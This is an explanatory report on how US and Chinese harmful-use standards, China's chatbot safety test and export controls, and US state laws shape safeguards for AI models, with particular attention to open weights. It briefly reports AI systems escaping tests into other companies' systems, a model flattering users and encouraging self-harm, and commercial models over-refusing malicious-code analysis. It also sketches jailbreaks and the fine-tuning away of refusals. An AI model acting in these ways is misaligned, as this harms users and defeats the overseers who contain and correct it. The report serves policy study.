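# How US and Chinese standards for harmful AI uses shape developers' safeguards, and whether those standards can be harmonised

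## What harmful-use standards and safeguards are

Companies that develop AI models try to keep people from using those models for harm, and governments increasingly tell them which harms to prevent. The American and Chinese governments forbid different things, so a company whose model reaches users in both countries has to decide which government's rules to build its safeguards around. Which safeguards do such companies build, and could the two governments agree on safeguards even where they will not agree on which uses to forbid?

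Whether the two countries' standards can be harmonised is a practical question, even though the US and China are unlikely to agree on a definition of forbidden political speech any time soon. Engineers in both countries face the same technical problem with models that anyone can download, because users can retrain them until they stop refusing harmful requests.

### Standards and the harms they cover

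A *harmful-use standard* is a law, official standard or government guideline that sets out which uses or outputs of an AI model a developer must prevent. It can include a list of harms, a test of whether the developer has complied, and a required protection. For example, a hypothetical standard on biological weapons could list one harm, help with making a dangerous pathogen. Its test could be a set of 500 questions, nearly all of which the model must refuse. The required protection could be a filter that blocks such questions before they reach the model.

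A government may set only one or two of these parts. If it sets a list but no test, developers decide how much protection is enough. If the test is poor, they may game it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that without common tests of how models hold up when users alter them, developers have a reason to game evaluations with superficial safeguards.

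The harms on the lists fall into two broad kinds. *Content harm* comes from people seeing or spreading the output. Sexual images of children are an example, and Casper and colleagues report that altered versions of freely downloadable image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic ones. *Capability harm* comes from what the output enables someone to do. For example, instructions for making a pathogen cause injury only if someone acts on them. Some cases involve both kinds, such as a fraudulent email that does harm partly by deceiving the reader and partly by giving the sender access to a bank account.

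China's 2023 rules for generative AI concentrate on matters such as content control (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*), while US government testers concentrate on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. The kind of harm affects which safeguards are available. According to Casper and colleagues, removing a whole scientific field from a model's training data seems to leave a lasting gap in what the model can do, whereas removing toxic language does not durably change how it behaves.

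Four public bodies come up repeatedly in this field. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates and censors online services. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) writes China's national standards for cybersecurity and AI safety. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for national-security risks. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the center's new name, but its published model assessments use the old one. The center has a budget of $10 million a year and has stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News (2026), *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. The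 UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation in the British government, studies the risks of advanced AI and develops ways to reduce them.

### Open weights and fine-tuning

A model's *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns a question into an answer. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help. Most leading American companies keep the weights of their best models on servers they control, and users send questions over the internet. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download, run and alter. People often call such models "open source", but Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves that term for releases that also include the training data and code.

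*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on new examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own style of medical notes, or a university might adapt one to a language the developer neglected. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals, if someone trains it on examples in which it complies with harmful requests. A small number of examples can be enough, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. The framework adds that harmless training data can weaken refusals too, without the user intending it.

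*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face holds thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced open-weight models, with their safeguards removed. Licences that forbid certain uses do little to stop this. The paper cites Meta's licence as evidence that such terms are hard to enforce, because it ruled out military use and Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models anyway.

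Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model after release. They can take down the download page, but existing copies keep working. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI hosts, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

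Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, so users everywhere inherit whatever protections those developers built in or left out. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how far open-weight models trail closed ones. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. For the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, the gap was 177 days. The calculation counts only closed models that the public could use, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of model ability, put the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

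By either figure, a dangerous capability that first appears in a service with safeguards is likely to appear in a downloadable model within months. Chinese open-weight models are also widely used. Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* cites a Mozilla report that they made up seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026.

### Where a safeguard can sit

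A *safeguard* is any technical measure meant to stop people from using a model for harm. Developers can add safeguards at several stages, starting before training.

The earliest safeguard is *data filtering*, which removes hazardous material, such as papers on how viruses become more contagious, from the training data so that the model never learns it. In the AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, technical staff rated filtering one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models, along with audits in which examiners get full access to the weights. The institute contributed to the main experiment behind that judgement, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which models trained on filtered data withstood hostile fine-tuning far longer than models that researchers had tried to make safe after training. However, filtering doesn't prevent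 a model from using a virology paper that a user supplies.

The next safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer teaches the model to decline certain requests. Users try to get around it with *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. The opposite failure is *over-refusal*, where a model turns down legitimate work. Hall describes a case from the summer of 2026 in which an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model.

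Developers can then alter the weights further so that refusals, or gaps in knowledge, survive later fine-tuning. *Tamper resistance* is how well a safeguard survives later changes to the weights. Casper and colleagues note that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so researchers measure tamper resistance against an *attack budget*, meaning the data, computing power and skill they assume the attacker has. So far, outside testers have usually needed only a small budget to undo these safeguards.

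Data filtering, refusal training and tamper resistance are *model-level safeguards*. They are built into the weights, so every downloaded copy has them at first. *System-level safeguards* are added around the model by whoever runs it. Input filters check the user's question before it reaches the main model, and output filters check the answer before it reaches the user. These filters are often smaller AI models. Account monitoring links requests to a customer, so the company can spot a pattern across many conversations and end that customer's access.

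The last point is the decision whether to release the weights at all. A developer can withhold them, publish them, or take a middle course, such as giving vetted researchers access first. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025, its staff fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. They concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available, and the company released the weights. Özcan and colleagues find the method sensible but object that the company set its own threshold and had no outside oversight.

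### One request, hosted and downloaded

Neither the US nor the Chinese government wants an AI model to tell someone, step by step, how to make a flu virus spread more easily between people.

On a hosted service, he needs an account. He types the question, and the input filter blocks it. He rewrites it as a scene from a novel, which gets past the filter, but the model refuses. He then tries a jailbreak from an online forum, and the model begins to answer. Its developer had filtered the relevant virology out of the training data, so the answer is vague and partly wrong, and the output filter blocks it. By now the monitoring system has flagged the account. An employee closes it, and the company updates the filters to catch that jailbreak.

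None of these layers is reliable alone, and a determined attacker may get through all of them, but only while the company is watching and can change its defences. Tamper resistance matters little here because the attacker has no access to the weights, except when a company sells fine-tuning as a service. Tse and colleagues note that customers can use fine-tuning to override a hosted model's refusals.

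Now he downloads the same model and runs it on his own machines. The developer can't monitor his use, has no account to close, and can't take back the released weights. The developer may have published a filter with the weights, but he can run the model without it. The refusal training is still there, but he can remove it by fine-tuning or, if he lacks the skill, look for a copy with it already removed. Tse and colleagues stress that one capable team can remove the safeguards and republish the model, after which ordinary users need no expertise.

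Two safeguards can hinder someone who wants to misuse a model by removing its refusals. Tamper resistance makes the refusals harder to remove, and data filtering limits what the model knows once they are gone. The person can still give the model scientific papers or train it on the missing material.

The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware to run and still more to fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger from them to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Many people also use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can put filters and monitoring back, but this protects the public only from people who choose to use such a company.

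### What an agreement could cover

*Harmonisation* means bringing two jurisdictions' requirements into line, and it can apply to any of the three parts of a standard. The two governments could adopt the same rule about which uses to prevent. They could keep separate rules but share a test, for instance by measuring tamper resistance against the same attack budget. They could also require the same protection. *Mutual recognition* is less demanding, because each government accepts the other's test results or approvals without adopting the same rule. For example, each would accept a report on a model's tamper resistance from a laboratory in the other country.

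Some safeguards are easier than others to separate from the list of harms they guard against. A training method that makes refusals hard to remove could in principle protect a refusal to discuss either pathogens or a banned political topic. That makes the method easier to share, but it also gives each government a reason to worry about how the other would use it. Data filtering is harder to separate because someone has to decide what to remove.

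When Özcan and colleagues surveyed the field in July 2025, they found no commonly adopted standard, in any jurisdiction or across the industry, for deciding when a developer may release an advanced model's weights. One company could therefore publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

The texts of laws and standards are evidence of what each government asks for, but not of whether anyone complied. Economic theory can explain why a rule would lead a company to build one safeguard and neglect another. Tests of released models by government institutes and academics show which protections a model has in practice, but seldom why, since a developer may block a request to satisfy a regulator, to protect its reputation, or because its staff think it right. Companies' own policies can help explain their reasons, to the extent that their accounts of their motives can be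 trusted.

A protection would have to work before governments could share it, and laboratory experiments on fine-tuning can measure whether it does for a stated attack budget. The record of talks shows what the US and Chinese governments have been willing to sign. Expert proposals go further than the talks have, and many rely on those laboratory results.

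## What China's rules tell developers to prevent

China's binding rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer a service to the public, and mostly concern what the service's answers may contain. Chinese officials have begun to address weapons and hacking too, but so far mainly in guidance and drafts.

### The 2023 rules and the duty to file

China's internet regulator, the CAC, and six other central bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services on July 10, 2023. As issued, the Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company or university that develops a model without offering it to that public.

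Providers of services with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities" must also carry out a safety assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC. The official wording is broad enough to cover a general chatbot, since people can use one to write and spread opinions.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the details of the assessment. The government issued it on April 25, 2025, and it took effect on November 1. The "T" in its number means the standard is recommended rather than mandatory. It has more influence in practice than that status suggests, because it is meant to support filing and to serve as a reference for regulators and outside evaluators.

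The standards committee TC260 oversaw the drafting. The developers Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped write the tests that their own services have to pass. Universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security also took part.

### Thirty-one risks

An appendix to the standard lists 31 risks in five classes.

| Class | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
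|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism or obscenity | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Disclosing trade secrets, infringing intellectual property | 20 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy, danger to health | 20 |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful medical answers | 20 |

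The 17 risks in the top two rows concern political and social content. They get the most test questions, and they are the only ones for which a provider must build a list of forbidden keywords and test whether the model refuses.

The 31 risks don't explicitly include weapons or hacking. A regulator could perhaps treat instructions for making a pathogen as "endangering national security", a danger to another person's health, or content prohibited by other laws, which the list includes as a catch-all. The list also includes promoting terrorism, but that describes a recruitment speech better than an answer about chemistry. A provider could therefore test for every listed risk without asking its model about pathogens or breaking into networks.

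### How a provider would pass

Suppose a Chinese company is preparing a text chatbot that works in Chinese and English. Before collecting training data, staff take a random sample from each source, such as a website or a purchased dataset, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a term that covers the 29 risks in the first four classes. They sample again after collecting the data, then filter all of it with keywords, classifiers (smaller models that sort text into categories) and manual checks. In the assessment, examiners read at least 4,000 items, of which 96% must be clean, and run automated checks on at least a tenth of the data, with a pass mark of 98%.

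During training, developers must treat the safety of the model's answers as one of their main measures of quality. The standard suggests that they either keep a bank of questions that draw bad answers and train the model against them, or fine-tune it on examples that staff have labelled for safety. At least one reviewer must approve each labelled example.

The company then prepares its test materials:

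- a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each risk in the "socialist core values" class and 100 for each kind of discrimination
- a main bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with 20 or more for each of the 17 political and social risks
- at least 500 questions that the model should answer.

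The company has to update the question banks at least once a month. The main bank must have at least 2,000 questions, but the minimums for each risk add up to only 1,130, so the company decides how to spread the other 870 or more.

The questions that the model should answer guard against over-refusal. They must cover subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A chatbot that declined every question about Chinese politics would therefore fail. Under the standard, providers should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and answer all others.

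In the tests, people mark the answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from the main bank, and software marks the answers to at least 1,000. In both cases, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. Examiners also draw at least 300 questions from each of the two refusal banks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse (285 of 300) and no more than 5% of those it should answer (15 of 300).

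After launch, the company has to screen what users type, suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal content, employ monitoring staff in proportion to the size of the service, and repeat its own safety assessment after each important update.

These pass marks are averages, so a model can pass while failing every question on one risk. Suppose the main bank contains 2,000 questions, 50 of them on separatism, and the model answers all 50 badly. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them, so a model that answered everything else well would score about 97.5%. The same can happen in the refusal test. If 20 of its 500 questions are about separatism, a sample of 300 would include about 12, and the model can miss 15 and still pass.

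Adding pathogens as a thirty-second risk would therefore not be enough to keep out a model that explained how to make one. The standard would also need a separate and much stricter pass mark for pathogens, because a single accurate answer about how to make one could cause a disaster, whereas a regulator may care mainly about how often political slogans or insults appear.

Companies also write their own test questions, and the standard does not require them to keep training questions separate from test questions, so a company could do well by training on questions much like those in its test. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, says in its introduction that fierce competition and the fast pace of new models make it unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter requirements.

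### The service or the weights

The duty falls on whoever runs the public service. The standard defines a provider as someone who offers generative AI through an interactive or programmable interface, such as a chat page or an API (a connection that lets other software send questions to the model). Publishing a model's weights offers neither kind of interface, so as the standard is worded, a Chinese developer that did only that would not have to pass the test. A company that used those weights to build a public chatbot in China would have to pass it.

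Even so, the standard affects what ends up in the weights. It measures the 90% pass rate on the model's original output, before any other processing, so a provider whose model falls short has to change the model itself, through data filtering or refusal training, rather than add a filter after it. If the provider publishes the same model, people abroad who download it get the refusals too. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observes that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights at release.

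The standard doesn't require those refusals to survive fine-tuning. Examiners test the model as the provider supplies it, and the provider reassesses it after its own updates, but not after changes made by others. Providers must check for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and watch for attacks through user input, but no one has to measure how well the refusals resist tampering.

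The standard has rules for models that run on a user's phone or computer. The user must activate the service through an official channel, and the device must carry a module that checks answers against a keyword library, keeps safety logs and receives updates when the device goes online. These rules could work for an assistant that a phone maker installs, but they have no effect on someone who downloads the raw weights and runs them with their own software.

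### Framework 2.0 and catastrophic misuse

Chinese officials dealt with weapons more directly in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre published it in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance. The framework lists nearly thirty risks and pairs each with technical countermeasures, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). The risks range from forbidden content and job losses to people losing control of advanced AI systems.

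The drafters warn of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" related to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. They fear that terrorists could acquire such knowledge through retrieval, in which an AI system looks up documents and uses them in its answer. One of their countermeasures is to keep sensitive data about these weapons out of the training data. This filtering suits open-weight models, but it does little to stop terrorists from acquiring the knowledge through retrieval.

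Sheehan and Singer consider the framework the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. It covers two risks: flaws in a published model can spread to everything built on it, and criminals can more easily train "malicious models". Its only proposed countermeasure is to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread from foundation and open-source models, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Such an assessment might help a hospital that unknowingly builds on a flawed model, but it would do little to stop a criminal from deliberately removing a model's refusals.

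For loss of control, the drafters suggest circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. A developer could not use either on downloaded copies.

The framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer compare it to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary, but they expect Chinese bodies to turn China's framework into binding rules much faster. Four months after the first version came out in 2024, TC260 drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. The grades would depend on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

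The drafters released an English translation and call for international cooperation in places, but Sheehan and Singer think they wrote mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. If they are right, the framework shows which dangers Chinese experts recognise and was not meant as an initial proposal for an agreement with the US.

### Whether to restrict open weights

Chinese officials have strong reasons to let companies publish their models. The first reason given in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) is China's shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of America's computing power. Publishing the weights lets developers elsewhere improve the models and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to them. Government offices, banks and the armed forces can also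 run a published model offline on secret data, without relying on a foreign supplier that could cut them off.

Chinese scholars also see a danger in publishing model weights. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May 2026, Gu Lingyun of Peking University pointed out that neither developers nor regulators can see where the weights go. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed treating three kinds of technology differently. Developers of basic models would only have to file with the authorities, frontier models would go through security assessments and export controls, and technology central to national security would in principle stay closed.

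In a 2026 article that Cheung and Wang describe, Huang Li calls for a list of models whose weights no one may publish. The list would include any model that people could use to work out how to synthesise the components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find weaknesses in computer systems. Such a rule would directly target capability harm, and it would apply to the weights whether or not anyone offered the model to the public as a service.

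Cheung and Wang conclude that Beijing is converging on some form of tiered control. They note that by late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the idea to the public, and that the Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) to discuss limits on the most advanced models. But when they wrote in August, neither the idea nor the limits had appeared in legislation. Zhou Hui, one of the scholars who favour tiers, led the drafting of a Model Law on Artificial Intelligence at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, but it is an expert proposal that neither the legislature nor the State Council commissioned.

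Webster thinks the Chinese government wants both openness and security in AI and has not decided how to balance them. On July 17, 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". Some observers took this as a decision to keep publishing models whatever the risk. Webster disagrees, noting that Xi's next point was about security and "controllability" and that Xi ended by urging better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 development plan, written before today's language models existed. The Interim Measures contain a similar pairing, committing the state to equal emphasis on development and security.

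Webster's reading of the speech itself seems better to me, but his view is fairly close to Cheung and Wang's, since a tiered system would be one way to strike the balance he describes.

Webster argues that officials evidently did not consider the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, because the government could have stopped them.

He doubts that fear of dissidents will change officials' minds. The best models need very expensive hardware, and anyone who used one to organise people would still have to reach them through platforms that check identities and monitor users. He thinks officials would be more likely to act if AI-assisted hacking began to threaten Chinese interests.

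### The proposed export catalogue

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and its science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, including some related to hacking, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The public could comment until November 15. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) noted on October 22 that the ministries had not yet issued a final catalogue.

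One part has been in force since October 16. Companies must register with the commerce ministry before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign ownership or control. They must state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. The requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

The draft would prohibit the export of 14 technologies and restrict another 26, which companies could export only with a licence. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, the Xinhua reporters 谢 and 黄 (Xie and Huang, 2026) write that the prohibited list includes technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and the restricted list includes AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. The ministry's spokesperson told them that attackers could use such tools against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems,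 and that non-state groups might obtain them. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would also prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

Large models would face a restriction based on size. The business outlet 财新 (Caixin), in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), put the threshold at two trillion parameters, or individual weights. Size is easy to check but is only a rough guide to danger, because a size threshold could exempt a smaller model that specialises in hacking and restrict a larger one that is harmless.

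The export controls would not cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. A new open release of restricted technology, such as model weights, would count as an export, but the developer would get an automatic licence, and Xie and Huang report that approval would be close to immediate.

The rules for other ways of supplying a model abroad are less intuitive. If a Chinese company installed a restricted model on a Brazilian bank's servers, that would be an export. If it ran the model on its own cloud servers in Brazil, it could get an automatic licence. It would not be exporting the model if the bank only sent questions through an API, app or website, or if a lightweight version ran on a user's device.

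The controls therefore govern where the technology goes but don't require safeguards against misuse. A foreign hacker could query a restricted model through an API without any export, and an open release would give him the whole model under an automatic licence. Still, licensing would give officials a record of each new release, and they could later make approval harder if they decided open weights were too dangerous.

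The prohibition on malicious-code technology could matter more, depending on how officials apply it. Any model good enough at programming to be useful can also write some malicious code. If the prohibition covers only tools built for that purpose, it would not apply to ordinary open-weight models. Read more broadly, it could cover the models that Chinese companies are most eager to publish.

### Political control or catastrophic misuse

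Sheehan and Singer argue that China has written its binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns, and they don't expect that to change. The national standard supports their argument, since its drafters listed inciting subversion first and required more test questions about it than about breaches of privacy.

There is also evidence that Chinese policy now covers extreme risks. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considers the discussion of these risks one of the most important changes in Framework 2.0 because it brought AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction into policy. The October proposal would turn part of that concern into law. Besides malicious code, it would prohibit exports of certain technologies involving disease-causing microorganisms. The commerce ministry cited public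 health and biosecurity as the reasons in answers that the financial site 金融界 (JRJ) published as *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

Each view is right about different documents. Officials have recognised catastrophic misuse in guidance and proposed limits on some of the technology behind it, but the test that a public chatbot must pass still mainly covers content. A developer who does only what the test requires will train the model to refuse political and social content, but will not need to make those refusals hard to remove or check what the model knows about pathogens. TC260 could change this without a new law by adding weapons and hacking to the 31 risks and giving each its own pass mark.

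## What American rules tell developers to prevent, and how the two sets compare

The United States has no counterpart to China's list of 31 risks. Developers have to infer American governments' expectations from a presidential order, voluntary guidance, purchasing rules, criminal statutes and the laws of two states. The rules written for AI developers mostly concern capability harms, especially hacking and weapons, and none sets a pass mark that a model must reach before the public can use it.

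### The June 2026 order on testing before release

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, is the main federal measure. Under the order, government agencies develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order does not mention biological weapons, chemical weapons or loss of control.

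A developer can volunteer to have a model assessed. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. This is meant to let operators of critical infrastructure use the model for defence before attackers can use it against them.

The order attaches no consequence to a bad result, and it rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. Trump had cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier version. According to PBS, he told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), nonetheless regards the order as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. MacCarthy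 (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls the scheme voluntary in name only because a company that refuses risks export controls or some other intervention, but he gives no example of a company that suffered for refusing.

The order's text doesn't distinguish open-weight models from others, but MacCarthy reports that the review programme apparently excludes them. He attributes this partly to a campaign led by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. He objects that the exclusion leads to odd results. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, which could then be exempt from a review that would apply if Meta kept the weights private.

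The order also directs federal prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. Those laws apply whether the hacker used a hosted model or a downloaded one, but they place no duty on the model's developer.

### Guidance, purchasing rules and criminal law

America's AI Action Plan, which set out the administration's general policy in July 2025, encourages open-weight models because the administration wants the models that others build on to reflect American values. The plan leaves developers to decide whether to publish weights.

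NIST's draft guidance on misuse, which the agency revised in January 2025, is voluntary but goes into more detail about safeguards. It advises developers to predict how people might misuse a model, measure how much the model would help them, and release it only once the risk is under control. The revised draft has specific advice on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, and it also addresses open-weight models.

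Federal purchasing rules are binding, but only on companies that sell to the government. Trump signed three executive orders to accompany the Action Plan, including one called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). CIO Dive quotes him as saying the government would no longer buy AI that "has been infused with partisan bias".

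The order sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. A model must give truthful answers and acknowledge uncertainty. It must also be politically neutral, meaning that its developer may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can use documents, such as evaluation results and the model's standing instructions, to show that they comply, and they generally don't have to hand over the weights. A contractor that installed an open-weight model for an agency would have to meet these terms, but a developer that only published the weights would not.

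Federal criminal law forbids people to make, share or possess sexual images of children, including computer-generated ones that a viewer could not tell from photographs. It applies to someone using a downloaded image model at home, but it doesn't require the model's developer to filter the training data or add any other safeguard. It may also discourage testing, because staff who prompt their own model to see whether it will produce such images could be breaking the same law.

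### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California was the first state to pass a safety law for frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 (law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

The law's text, which the online archive AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and by what the model does. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute materially to it by doing one of three things:

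- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The part about cyberattacks covers only attacks that a model carries out without human supervision. If a criminal directs a model step by step while breaking into a power company, the attack would probably fall outside the definition, however much damage it did. The weapons part also covers a model that helps a human attacker.

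The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form outside AI models. A developer could therefore argue that its model poses no catastrophic risk when it repeats a published virology paper. The argument would be weaker if the model combined details from 30 papers into a working method.

SB 53 applies to *frontier developers*, which have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, would take about 116 days to perform that many. Most of the duties fall on *large* frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models might also become dangerous and that the state might then need further laws.

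A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, which protections it then applies, and how it uses outside assessors. The company must review the framework every year and publish any major change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

When they release a new model, all frontier developers must publish a transparency report that states the model's intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

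Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to that office, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including for breaking its own framework.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. The first version, signed by the governor on December 19, 2025, required safety protocols before release and annual reviews, with fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* by the privacy association IAPP. The governor then negotiated amendments with legislators and signed them on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Wiley.

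The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) has the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law and the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, rather than California's 15 days, and requires them to describe their safety practices "in detail". The legislative tracker BillTrack50 lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

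A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme. It can pass incident reports to other authorities, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Another bill, listed as in committee by the New York State Senate (2026), would have the office set minimum standards for developers' frameworks. That would bring New York closer to the Chinese approach, in which officials decide how much protection is enough.

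### An open-weight release under the state laws

Suppose an American company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and plans to publish the weights in March 2027. Both state laws define deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing the weights counts as deployment.

The company must have a safety framework and publish a transparency report by the day it releases the model. Officials do not test the model before release. The company decides which capabilities are too dangerous and which protections to apply, but it must describe its approach honestly.

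If a company promises in its framework to fine-tune each model for malicious tasks before publishing the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, it breaks the law by skipping that step. If the framework doesn't mention fine-tuning, the company can publish a model whose refusals anyone could remove in an afternoon and still comply with the law.

A week later, someone removes the model's refusals and uploads the altered version. The company probably doesn't have to report this. Changes to a model's weights count as a critical safety incident only if they are unauthorised and lead to death or injury, and open-weight licences usually allow users to modify the model.

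Suppose a group uses the altered copy to make a pathogen that seriously injures 60 people. If the model contributed materially, the company would probably have to report the incident to both states. But the company cannot monitor downloaded copies, so it might first learn of the attack from the news.

### Federal pre-emption

The White House has tried to weaken state AI laws but cannot repeal them by executive order. Its December 2025 order instead relies on Justice Department lawsuits and on cutting federal broadband money, according to IAPP. The department then joined the developer xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

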